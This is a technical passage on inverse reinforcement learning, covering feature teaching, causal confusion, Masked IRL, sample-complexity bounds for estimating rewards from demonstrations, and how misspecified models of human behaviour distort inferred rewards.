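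To find out whether other people could teach features, the researchers recruited 12 users with technical backgrounds. Because of the COVID pandemic, the participants dragged a simulated arm with a cursor instead of guiding a real one. Each gave ten traces for each of the three features. The features they taught had much smaller errors than untrained networks and did not differ significantly from features taught by experts in the same simulator (p = 0.0964), though with 12 people this is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

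The researchers then used each participant's feature as the one missing feature and set its weight with expert corrections. The resulting rewards were more accurate than those from deep IRL, even though deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm (F(1, 62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001).

The advantage disappeared when the robot had to learn every feature from the 12 participants, and the researchers found no significant difference between the method and deep IRL. In this version, the person teaches the features one at a time and then gives one to three demonstrations to show how they combine. With traces from an expert, the learned rewards were again more accurate overall than those from deep IRL, although deep IRL eventually learned a good reward when height above the table was the only feature. One imperfect feature still helped a robot that already had good ones, but errors in several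 features apparently cancelled the benefit. The researchers partly blame the simulator, because distances in three dimensions are hard to judge on a flat screen.

As in the correction study, the researchers told participants what to teach. They haven't tested whether people can teach a feature they care about but have never put into words. They also point out that someone may not know how to teach an abstract feature such as comfort. It's hard to imagine where a trace for comfort would start.

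### Features built from demonstrations

Researchers had previously tried to construct features without extra teaching. Bobu and colleagues describe one method, from Levine, Popović and Koltun's *Feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning* (2010), which joins simple components with logical "and". For example, such a method could combine "in the left lane" and "near another car" into one feature that is present only when both are true. It performed well in environments with separate, countable states but wasn't suitable for continuous ones. A designer still had to provide the components, so the method could only combine what the robot already measured.

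Neural networks remove more of the designer's work because they don't need a list of features or a formula for each one. For example, a network that receives the distances to other cars can learn the sharp cut-off that no weight on the previous section's closeness feature could express. If the only problem is that the designer chose the wrong formula or combination of measurements, a network may solve it.

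If nothing in a car's data indicates ice, no network can learn from that data how the driver feels about it. The argument about invisible features and teaching risk therefore still applies, but the invisible features are now those that can't be computed from the network's inputs, rather than every feature missing from a list.

Even when features are learned, designers still have to decide by hand how to present the information. In Bobu and colleagues' experiments, the robot arm's seven joint angles and the positions of the objects determined everything else, but the networks learned features better when they also received the position and orientation of each joint, for a total of 97 numbers. Many of those numbers moved together, and the networks often relied on accidental patterns among them. The researchers cut the inputs to 36 numbers, but training on positions and orientations together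 was still surprisingly difficult, so they used only positions or only orientations for each feature.

### The right input among misleading ones

Suppose the robot in the cup example measures both height and distance from the laptop, and the low path is always the one farther from the laptop. The true weights of −2 for height and 0 for distance predict the person's choices perfectly, but so do 0 and +2, or −1 and +1. A learner that starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them by gradient ascent will end at −1 and +1, because each update changes the two weights by equal amounts in opposite directions.

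If someone moves the laptop closer to the low path than to the other one, the two effects cancel. The robot becomes indifferent between the paths, although the person would still usually take the low one. No feature is missing, and more demonstrations with the laptop in its original place would not change either weight.

This mistake is called causal confusion: a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using learners that infer rewards from people's stated preferences between behaviours. They found that irrelevant features, noise in the preferences, and incomplete observation of the state can all make it worse. Agents that optimised these rewards tended to move into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high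 and the true reward was low. These results concern comparisons rather than demonstrations, but the same mistake can occur when learning a reward from demonstrations whenever two inputs vary together.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses "reward confusion" to mean causal confusion that arises while learning a reward. It also describes a related failure in the computer game CoinRun, where agents could learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Those agents were learning behaviour from a given reward, so the example shows that two goals can be indistinguishable in training even when the reward is correct.

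### Asking a language model what matters

One way to separate such inputs is to let the person say what she cares about. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives a large language model her instruction and a description of the robot's inputs. The model returns a mask, a list that marks each input as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask marks only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant.

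The simplest way to use a mask would be to delete the irrelevant inputs, but then the reward could never recover one that the model had rejected by mistake. Masked IRL instead changes each supposedly irrelevant input at random during training and penalises the network if its reward changes in response:

total loss = IRL loss + λ · average of Σ mⱼ · |r(s with input j changed) − r(s)|,

where mⱼ is 1 for an input marked irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The IRL loss measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations.

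In the cup example, suppose the person says, "Keep it low", and the mask marks the laptop as irrelevant. Any weight on the laptop adds to the loss, so the best solution is the true one, −2 for height and 0 for the laptop. A mask that wrongly marked height as irrelevant would lead to weights of 0 for height and +2 for the laptop, which is worse than using no mask. The demonstrations can't correct this error, because they fit both solutions equally well.

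Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that delivers a coffee mug, using 19 numbers as inputs. In simulation, they created 242 artificial preferences, each rewarding, penalising or ignoring each of five properties of the arm's path. They judged a learned reward by how often it gave the better of two new paths a higher score. On average across their tests, a similar network that received the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations as their method to perform comparably.

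People often leave something out of an instruction, as in "Stay away". A second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the person meant. In tests with only one relevant property at a time, it found the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how accurate the masks were with each kind of instruction.

| Instruction | Share of inputs marked relevant that really were | Share of relevant inputs that the mask kept |
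|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by the model | 70.5% | 88.2% |

Clarifying the instructions removed many irrelevant inputs from the masks, but the masks also missed slightly more of the relevant ones. Missing a relevant input is the more serious error if the demonstrations don't contradict it, since the penalty then teaches the network to ignore something the person cares about. The same can happen even with an accurate language model if the person never mentions one of her priorities, perhaps because she thinks it's obvious.

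In a test on a real robot arm, two experts guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. The robot then used each learned reward to choose among recorded paths. Its choices lost 44.8% less true reward with masks from the language model than with no masks, and 59.4% less with perfect masks. The researchers ran no study with ordinary users who described their own wishes.

Masked IRL selects from the inputs it already has, so it can help with misleading inputs but not with missing ones. Its inputs are 19 numbers that give the positions and orientations of the hand, the objects and the person at a single moment. If someone asks the robot to carry the mug gently, the relevant input is speed, which no mask can select because it isn't among the 19.

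## What a small set of demonstrations leaves undetermined

A robot may measure everything a person cares about and still learn the wrong weights because she has shown it too little. With few demonstrations, its averages of those measurements are noisy, though more demonstrations of the same kind reduce the noise. Repetition doesn't help when her demonstrations come from only a few situations, because they don't show what she would do in others.

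The earlier example of a cup that can take a low or a high path shows the effect of noise. The person takes the low path 90% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of −0.73 on height. If she gives ten demonstrations, the learner infers that weight only if exactly nine are low, which has a 39% chance of happening. With eight low paths (a 19% chance), it infers a weight of −0.46. With ten (a 35% chance), no finite weight fits best, because a more negative weight always fits better. After 1,000 demonstrations, the estimate will usually lie between −0.67 and −0.81. But more demonstrations won't show whether she wants coffee kept away from laptops if there is never a laptop on the table.

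### A cliff that the person never approaches

A learner can also infer something from the situations a person deliberately avoids. Suppose a person can walk home in five steps along a cliff edge or in eight steps inland. Each step has a reward of −1. On the cliff path she would fall 1% of the time, with a penalty of F. The cliff path is therefore worth −5 − 0.01F to her, and the inland path is worth −8. If she acts optimally and always walks inland, 0.01F must be at least 3, so F is at least 300. Penalties of 300 and 1,000,000 are both consistent with this behavior, so the learner can't distinguish between them by watching more of her walks.

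A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the cliff path with probability σ(3 − 0.01F), so a long run of inland walks is slightly more informative. Ten inland walks in a row rule out values of F below about 405 at the 95% level. A thousand raise that lower limit to 880, and a million raise it to 1,570. Each tenfold increase in the number of walks adds only about 230. The walks set no upper limit on F, so a maximum likelihood estimate keeps growing until the programmer stops the algorithm or adds a penalty on large weights.

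The missing information matters when circumstances change. Suppose the person buys boots that reduce her chance of falling to one in 10,000. A navigation app that estimates F at 1,570 will recommend the cliff path, because the expected penalty for falling is only 0.16 and the path saves three steps. If the true F is 1,000,000, the expected penalty is 100, which outweighs the three steps saved.

### How many demonstrations it takes to match a person

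Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for imitation, described earlier, assumed that the learner knew the person's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many demonstrations are enough to estimate them. Suppose that there are k features, each between 0 and 1, and that the sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's true return is at most ε below the person's if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

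m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The bound comes from a standard inequality for averages. The chance that one feature's average is off by more than a given amount shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows. All k averages must be accurate at once, and their errors combine, so each must be more accurate when there are more features. The required number of demonstrations therefore grows slightly faster than k, and it quadruples when ε is halved.

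The return here is at most 1/(1 − γ), so ε(1 − γ) is the permitted loss as a share of that maximum. For a robot with eight features, a permitted loss of 10% and a 95% chance of success, the bound is about 9,200 demonstrations. With 64 features, it is about 100,000. Reducing the permitted loss to 1% multiplies either number by 100.

Far fewer demonstrations than these are usually enough. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature for each region and rewards in only a few regions. The learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, although it didn't have to learn the transition probabilities from them. Methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more demonstrations.

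The bound also depends on the units of the features. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) notes that Abbeel and Ng implicitly assume the learner knows the correct scale of each feature. If the true weight vector has a length of 10 in the learner's units instead of 1, the same mismatch in feature expectations can reduce expected reward by ten times as much.

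Even with enough demonstrations, the guarantee covers only the learner's performance, measured in features it already has. In the cliff example, a learner that matches the person's record of no falls does as well as she does whether F is 300 or 1,000,000, so it never has to determine which value is correct.

### Estimating every reward that fits

Some researchers avoid choosing one reward and instead estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the person's policy optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much data this takes for tasks with a fixed number of steps H. They start from a formula for the set. A reward function belongs to it if, at every step, it has the form

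r(s, a) = −A(s, a) · [1 if she never takes a in s, otherwise 0] + V(s) − E[V(s′)].

Here V can be any function of the state and the time step that is zero after the last step, and it produces the same kind of ambiguity as potential shaping. A(s, a) is how much worse an avoided action is than the best one, and it can be zero or any positive number. For the cliff path, A is 0.01F − 3. Metelli and colleagues limit all rewards to between −1 and 1, which also limits A, but the set still contains a wide range of A values.

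Their learner can choose any state, action and time step, and it then observes a possible next state and what the person would do. It must estimate the set so accurately that every reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa. For the hardest problems with S states and A actions, they proved that any method needs a number of samples proportional to at least

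H³SA/ε² · (ln(1/δ) + S).

The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of actions and with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the number of time steps requires eight times as many samples. If the transition probabilities don't change over time, the number grows only with the square of the horizon. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the number of samples, unless the required confidence is so high that the ln(1/δ) term dominates. A simple method that samples every combination of state, action and time step equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

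With 100 states, four actions, 20 steps, a required accuracy of 0.1 and a 3% chance of failure, the exact lower bound is about 6.8 million samples. This bound assumes that the learner already knows the person's policy, so these samples are for learning how the environment works. Learning the policy takes more samples, but their number doesn't depend on the required accuracy. If she always does the same thing in a given state at a given step, one observation of each pair of state and step is enough, for a total of 2,000. If she varies her actions, the learner has to find out which ones she ever takes, but not how often. An action she takes 10% of the time has a 97% chance of appearing within 34 observations.

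The learner needs so few demonstrations to learn the demonstrator's policy only because the theory assumes she always acts optimally. If a real person took a single careless action, the learner would treat it as optimal. Estimating the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations also doesn't determine which of them to use, which Metelli and colleagues list as an open question.

### When the learner has only a fixed record

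In most applications, the learner receives a record and can't visit other states or ask what the person would have done there, so its main problem is what the record leaves out. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, show that if some possible actions are missing, the learner generally can't determine the feasible set even from infinite data, because the data don't show where those actions lead. They therefore estimate the largest learnable set within the feasible set and the smallest learnable set that contains it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reports that these are the tightest learnable bounds on the feasible set.

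Suppose nobody has recorded how slippery the cliff path is. If the path were certain to make the person fall, any F of at least 3 would explain why she walks inland, so all these values belong to the outer set. If it were perfectly safe, no value of F would explain her choice. The inner set therefore contains only rewards that penalise the path itself, for example by subtracting 3 for using it. She doesn't dislike the path itself, so her true reward is in the outer set but not in the inner one.

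Rewards in the inner set are useful for reproducing her behaviour in the same environment, because they make it optimal no matter what the unrecorded actions would do. Lazzati and colleagues note that a learner can always make her behaviour optimal by assigning a reward of 0 to her actions and −1 to all others. But if someone builds a railing along the cliff, an agent whose reward penalises the path will still walk inland, while the person will take the shorter route.

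Coverage can also be partial. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by comparing how often some policy of interest visits each state and action with how often the record does. The average of these ratios must not exceed a number C\*. If an agent would take the cliff path on every walk and the record includes it once in 1,000 walks, the ratio for that path is 1,000. If the record never includes it, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Their method needs a number of recorded episodes that grows as

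H⁴SC\* · log N / ε²,

where log N measures how many candidate rewards the learner considers and is at most roughly proportional to S. The number of episodes therefore grows with the fourth power of the horizon and with up to the square of the number of states. It doesn't depend directly on the number of actions, but a record that has to cover more actions will usually have a higher C\*.

If the record consists only of the person's own demonstrations and the learner's error counts only where she goes, C\* is 1 and the rate improves to H³S · log N / ε². But the guarantee is weaker and doesn't cover accuracy on the cliff path.

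Zhao and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the learned reward wherever there are few recorded visits. This keeps the estimate from exceeding the corresponding reward in the true set, so an agent isn't drawn to a place merely because the learner overestimated its reward. The agent would then tend to stay off an unrecorded path. This is cautious, but it doesn't help explain why the person avoided the path.

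### Short and long feature lists

A missing feature causes errors that no amount of data removes. Giving the learner more features makes it more likely to include everything the person cares about, but it then has more weights to estimate and needs more data. Abbeel and Ng describe the extreme case, a separate feature for every state and action, which can represent any reward that depends on the state and action. In their grid experiment, telling the learner which regions had rewards reduced the number of demonstrations it needed. They also show that if the features miss part of the reward, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest amount missing in any state.

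Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two options that differ in 64 unrelated features. Eight of the features matter most to her, and the other 56 each have a weight of 0.05 in her reward function. If all the weights are small, each estimated weight has a standard error of about 2/√n after n choices, so the expected sum of squared errors over all 64 weights is about 256/n. A learner that estimates only the eight largest weights has an error of about 32/n from noise, plus an error of 56 · 0.05² = 0.14 from the weights it leaves out, which does not shrink as n grows.

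| Choices observed | Error with 8 features | Error with 64 features |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 1,600 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

With fewer than about 1,600 choices, the shorter list of features gives more accurate weights, even though it is incomplete. With only 100 choices, the longer list would be almost useless, because some combination of its 64 weights would nearly always predict every choice perfectly, even if the person had tossed a coin each time. The shorter list's weights are less accurate if the features it omits correlate with the ones it includes.

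### How much one person provides

People usually give far fewer than 1,600 demonstrations. In the study of coffee-carrying robots, each participant gave one per task, and in the test of Masked IRL on a real robot arm, the two experts together gave 24 for each preference. The Pittsburgh taxi records are much larger, averaging over 4,000 miles per driver, because the drivers were already driving for work. But passengers chose most of the destinations. Adding other people's data reduces noise only if those people share the same reward.

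Abbeel and Ng taught a simulated car five driving styles, and one of the two researchers demonstrated each style by driving for two minutes. With 15 features, their bound would require about 19,000 such drives, or 640 hours, to limit the loss to 10%. The algorithm still reproduced each style recognisably, partly because two minutes at ten samples a second contain many similar moments.

The learned weights were less reliable than the driving. In the "nice" style, the driver was supposed to avoid collisions and to prefer the right lane, then the middle, then the left, then off the road. The weights for the middle and left lanes were almost identical, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Driving off the road had a weight of −0.0439 on the left and −0.0035 on the right, although the instructions treated the two sides alike. The driver had spent 6.6% of the time off the road on the right and none on the left.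 Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense but that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

### Choosing what to ask

A learner that can choose the situations in which it observes a person can fill gaps in coverage. Researchers have studied this kind of active learning for reward estimation since at least 2009, the date of a paper Arora and Doshi cite. Zhao and colleagues analyse a learner that explores the environment and receives the person's feedback in each state it reaches. The feedback can be the action she would take or just whether the learner's own action is one she might take. The number of episodes needed then scales with the number of actions A instead of the coverage number C\*, and the guarantee covers every policy instead of one. With four actions, that factor is four, whereas C\* might be 1,000 or infinite.

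In the cliff example, the learner could ask whether she would take the cliff path if it saved a different number of steps. She should accept if the number saved is more than 0.01F. Suppose F is between 300 and 1,000,000. The learner first asks about a saving of 173 steps, which is the threshold if F is about 17,300. Her answer halves the range on a logarithmic scale. After four such questions, the learner knows F to within a factor of two, whereas a million ordinary walks gave it no upper limit on F.

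Active questions fix poor coverage wherever the learner can ask them, but they reduce noise only by avoiding uninformative observations. If a person is inconsistent, the learner still has to repeat questions about options she values almost equally. In the hardest problems that Metelli and colleagues consider, no way of choosing questions improves on sampling everything equally by more than a logarithmic factor. They leave open how much choosing questions can help on easier problems. A person's hypothetical answers may also differ from what she would do at a real cliff, and an experimenter can't reasonably test this by putting her at one.

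### Comparisons and imperfect demonstrators

A learner can also ask a person to compare recordings, including recordings of things she would never do. If she would rather walk 10,000 extra steps than fall, F is at least 10,000. Adding comparisons to demonstrations therefore improves coverage if the recordings show situations she avoids. Comparing two of her inland walks would reveal nothing about the cliff. Because each answer adds data, comparisons also reduce noise about whatever they include.

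Demonstrations from less skilled people can help in a similar way, because such people go where experts don't. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the learner knows an upper limit on how much true reward each demonstrator loses compared with an optimal one. The learner keeps only the rewards consistent with all these limits. Suppose the walker's neighbour has the same reward but always takes the cliff path, and the learner knows that the neighbour loses at most 10 per walk by doing so. Then 0.01F − 3 is at most 10, so F is at most 1,300. Together with the first person's walks, this narrows F to between 300 and 1,300.

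Kim and colleagues work out when another demonstrator is certain to rule out more reward functions. They scale each reward function so that its values are never negative and sum to 1. If the earlier demonstrators used 50 combinations of state and action, a reward spread evenly over those 50, and zero elsewhere, makes every earlier demonstrator look optimal. A new demonstrator who spends 20% of the time elsewhere would lose 0.2/50 = 0.004 under that reward. If the new demonstrator's true loss is known to be smaller than 0.004, that reward can be ruled out.

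With enough coverage of the right kind, the policy that is optimal under the true reward is provably nearly optimal under every remaining reward, even if none of the demonstrators was close to it. These results assume each demonstrator's frequencies are known, so they address coverage but not noise. They also require the limits to be correct. For example, if the neighbour actually loses 20 per walk, F is 2,300, and the learner has ruled out the true reward.

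Another approach asks people only to rank the demonstrations from worse to better, which is easier than stating a loss. Kim and colleagues report that existing theory for ranked demonstrations gives conditions for outperforming the demonstrators, but not for recovering the rewards that make the optimal policy optimal. They construct cases where the error of a ranking-based estimate stays fixed while the bound on their own method's error becomes as small as desired. Rankings also provide no information when the demonstrators are equally good at different tasks.

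### Informative priors

A prior can reduce the noise in an estimate. In the earlier example of a person choosing between routes, the weight on time has a standard error of about 0.2 after 100 choices. A prior centred on the true weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the uncertainty to about 0.09, as much as 400 more choices would. If the prior's centre is wrong by 0.5, the estimate after 100 choices will be off by about 0.4 on average. After 10,000 choices, that error shrinks to about 0.02.

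A prior doesn't make up for poor coverage, because the demonstrations can't correct it about situations they don't cover. Suppose the learner's prior gives equal probability to a fall having a penalty of 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. An optimal person who always walks inland rules out 100. The other three values then have a probability of one third each, however many times she walks home. If the prior had favoured 1,000 instead, the learner would still favour it after any number of walks, even if it were wrong.

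Priors can also restrict the reward. Shehab and colleagues, for example, prefer rewards that rarely change or need few features. A restriction helps choose among rewards that fit equally well, but Metelli and colleagues show that some common restrictions make the inferred reward very sensitive to noise. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a person chooses between two actions. The first leads to room A 51% of the time and to room B otherwise, and the second leads to each room half the time. She always picks the first action. If her reward can depend only on the room, she must like room A at least as much as room B. A learner that estimates 49% instead of 51% will infer that she likes room B at least as much as room A. Without the restriction, the learner could explain her choice by a slight liking for the action itself, and a small error in the probability would change the set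 of possible rewards only slightly.

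## Errors in the assumed model of human behaviour

A learner with the right features and plenty of varied demonstrations can still infer the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong model of how the person makes decisions. It will then attribute the effects of the person's impatience, false beliefs or lack of skill to their preferences.

### How impatience becomes a false preference

Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a prize that arrives ten steps later. The prize must be worth 1/0.9¹⁰ = 2.87 to her when it arrives. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer from the same indifference that the prize is worth 1/0.99¹⁰ = 1.11.

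The mistake matters when there is no delay. If she could have either the prize or a reward of 2 immediately, she would take the prize, but an assistant relying on the inferred value would choose the 2 for her. The learner has mistaken her impatience for a lack of interest in the prize, and seeing her repeat her original choice would only increase its confidence in that inference.

For a delay of n steps, the true value is (0.99/0.9)ⁿ = 1.1ⁿ times the inferred one, which is 1.1 times for one step, 2.6 times for ten and 117 times for 50. Choices with different delays could expose the error. If the same prize were only five steps away, she would be indifferent between it and 1.69 now, and the learner would infer a value of 1.78. Inferring 1.78 from one test and 1.11 from another for the same prize suggests that the assumed discount factor is wrong.

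If the learner had assumed 0.91, it would have inferred 2.57, which is about 10% too low. In this example, a small error in the behavioural model leads to a small error in the reward. Researchers disagree about how far this holds in general.

### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how a person's behaviour can differ from each standard model without leading a learner that assumes that model to wrong conclusions about her reward. They required the inferred reward always to have the same optimal policies as her true reward or, more strictly, always to rank all policies in the same order.

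How much error a learner can tolerate depends heavily on the model of behaviour it assumes. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. It gets the full ranking of policies right only if the person follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, though it may be wrong about β. Similarly, a learner that assumes the causal entropy model gets the full ranking right only if it is wrong about nothing except α, the weight on randomness. A learner that assumes optimality has neither guarantee if its model is wrong in any way.

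Suppose coffee is worth 2 to someone, tea 1 and water 0, but out of habit she takes coffee 60% of the time, water 30% and tea 10%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that coffee is better than water by 0.69 and better than tea by 1.79. It correctly identifies her favourite drink but would bring her water when the coffee runs out, even though she prefers tea.

This analysis treated two reward functions as either equivalent or different, so it couldn't separate slight errors from serious ones. Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct discount factors and transition probabilities would lead to similar policies, and left the question for later work. In 2024, they returned to it using the STARC distances described earlier, which run from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking). Skalse and Abate now called f "ε-robust" to g if four conditions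 hold:

1. Whenever one reward under f and another under g produce the same policy, the two rewards are at most ε apart.
2. Whenever two rewards produce the same policy under f, they are also at most ε apart, so the learner does well when its model is correct.
3. Every policy that g can produce is also possible under f, so the learner never observes something it considers impossible.
4. The two models really do differ.

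For the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, they found a necessary and sufficient condition. Whatever the person's reward is, she must behave exactly as f predicts for someone whose reward is at most ε away from hers. In the prize example, a person with a discount factor of 0.9 acts like someone with a discount factor of 0.91 who values the prize at 2.57. Such a substitution is harmless if it never moves the reward far. The optimality model fails for small ε in all but the simplest environment, because optimal behaviour leaves too much about the reward undetermined even when the model is correct.

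### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate proved that, for any ε below 0.5, none of the standard models is ε-robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, except in environments where actions make no difference. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities. Since almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, the learner is not guaranteed to do better than it would by picking a reward function at random.

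A small error in the discount factor does more damage when large rewards at different times nearly cancel, as in a loan. Suppose a person can borrow 905 now and repay 1,000 one step later, and her reward equals the money she gains or loses. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loan is worth 905 − 900 = 5 to her, so she usually takes it. A learner that assumes 0.91 values the loan at 905 − 910 = −5. If it is given her rewards for money and assumes Boltzmann rationality with the correct β, it can explain her behaviour only by adding a reward of 10 for borrowing itself. It would then accept a smaller loan of 447 for a repayment of 500, which is worth −3 to her.

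Errors in the probabilities that a person is assumed to believe are most damaging when an outcome is rare and very bad. In the earlier cliff example, a path along the edge saved three steps. If a person believes that she would fall once in 10,000 walks and is indifferent between the two paths, the penalty for a fall must be 30,000. A learner that assumes she expects to fall twice in 10,000 walks infers 15,000, so an error of 0.0001 in one probability halves the inferred penalty.

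The person's action probabilities may also differ slightly from the model's for no identifiable reason. If the policy changes continuously with the reward, as it does in the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, arbitrarily small differences can lead to a STARC distance of almost 1 between the true and inferred rewards. For example, if a person's reward is 0.01 higher for tea than for coffee, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 has her choosing tea 50.25% of the time. With the opposite preference, she would choose it 49.75% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

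Skalse and Abate concede that people are unlikely to have rewards so close to zero. But excluding small reward functions doesn't solve the problem. Rewards of 100 for coffee and 100.01 for tea are large, and swapping them still makes almost no difference to behaviour. In both cases, the harm is small, since serving the wrong drink reduces the reward by only 0.01. The distance is large because STARC measures harm relative to the difference between the best and worst policies, which is also tiny.

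These theorems describe the worst case, so a single pair of troublesome rewards can rule out a guarantee. Prior knowledge may exclude such pairs. For instance, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards or asking what happens with high probability instead of always.

### When a better model guarantees a better reward

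Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they begin with a negative result. They consider tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose policy is as close as desired to the learner's model in every state, but whose reward is very different from the inferred one. The squared error in the reward weights is more than half the largest possible value. The recorded actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take.

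The construction gives the person a bias towards the exact actions in the record. In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. The person's true reward favours low numbers, but she overrates a tiny interval near 1 by a factor of a billion. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, she chooses a number in it less than once in a million times, so her policy hardly differs from the model's. But if the only recorded action falls inside the interval, the learner infers that she likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the data and because actions just outside the interval remain very improbable.

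Their positive result applies to less contrived policies. Let D be the KL divergence from the person's real policy to the learner's model at her true reward weights, averaged over the states she visits. If both policies are strongly log-concave in the weights, then

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) · D.

A log-concave policy is one where the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the weights, curves downwards everywhere. "Strongly" means that it curves by at least a fixed amount, c. For unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound:

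1. At the true weights, the learner's model fits her behaviour worse than the real process does, by exactly D.
2. The learned weights fit at least as well as the true ones, but no better than the real process. Moving from the learned weights to the true ones therefore worsens the fit by at most D.
3. Because of the curvature, moving a distance x from the best fit worsens it by at least (c/2)x². So (c/2)x² is at most D, and x² is at most 2D/c.

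This version of the argument requires only the learner's model to be strongly log-concave. In the prize example, with β = 1 and possible prize values between 1 and 3, c is about 0.106 and D is 0.289. The bound allows an error of up to 2.34 in the value of the prize, and the actual error is 1.76. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the permitted error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

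The guarantee is weaker when people are very consistent. For two options that differ by one unit of a single feature, the curvature c is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first. For an undecided person, c is 0.25, so the multiplier 2/c is 8. For someone who chooses the same option 99% of the time, the multiplier is about 200.

Hong and colleagues also work out how much divergence a specific bias can cause. If the person's discount factor is γ and the learner assumes γ′, then

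D ≤ 2 · |A| · Rmax · |γ′ − γ| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ)),

where |A| is the number of actions and Rmax is the largest reward. A similar bound covers false beliefs about transition probabilities. Both shrink to zero as the model improves, which is the relationship that Skalse and Abate found missing. However, the numbers can be too large to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the limit on D is 4.4. A model that predicts one of two actions with 99.99% probability for someone who actually tosses a coin has a divergence of only 3.9. The limit falls to 0.04 if the learner assumes 0.9001.

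Log-concavity seems natural but can fail even in a simple case. Hong and colleagues remark that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. They also give a counterexample, a 3 by 3 grid in which one number θ, between 0 and 10, determines the rewards. From the centre, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore has two peaks as θ varies, whereas a log-concave function has only one. Observing the person go up doesn't show whether θ is low or high.

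### Tests in gridworlds and Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary biases produce large errors in the inferred reward, first in three simulated grids of 8 by 4 cells. A distant goal gave a reward of 3, a closer waypoint gave 1, and lava gave nothing and trapped anyone who entered it. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the goal's reward. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of an unintended move, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was safer. Others discounted the future too steeply and tended to settle for the waypoint.

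In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew with the policy divergence, but less than proportionally. The same false belief caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more there. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a craft on a pad. The learner inferred the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations at a time. One set of simulated players misjudged how much sideways acceleration their thrusters produced, and another hadn't finished learning the game.

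To study real human behaviour, the researchers recorded 10 people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The players generally failed to allow for gravity, and when the pad was off to one side, they often crashed before moving far enough across. The researchers then gave the learner models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation policy in different proportions. The reward error fell as the share of human play in the model increased, and no small error in the model produced a very bad estimate of the reward.

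These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. The learner had to infer only one number, which leaves little room for rewards of different kinds to compensate for each other. Its model of human behaviour also improved by moving directly towards the correct one, because the imitation policy was both the best model and the source of the data. Researchers don't normally have the correct model to move towards, and may correct one bias while leaving another that had partly offset it.

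### Why both analyses can be right

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a large error. Dividing every amount in the loan example by 1,000 shrinks the error from 10 to 0.01 in the Euclidean distance that Hong and colleagues use, but does not change the STARC distance. If taking or refusing the loan is the only decision, and both rewards are evaluated at the assumed discount factor of 0.91, the STARC distance is the largest possible, because the true reward favours refusing and the learned reward favours accepting.

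Hong and colleagues compare the weights directly because a learned reward is meant to be used in environments that nobody has specified yet, and some environments will magnify even a small disagreement between rewards. They conclude that no bound on performance is possible without knowing something about the new environment. Their guarantee that the weights are close therefore doesn't ensure that an agent using them will behave well.

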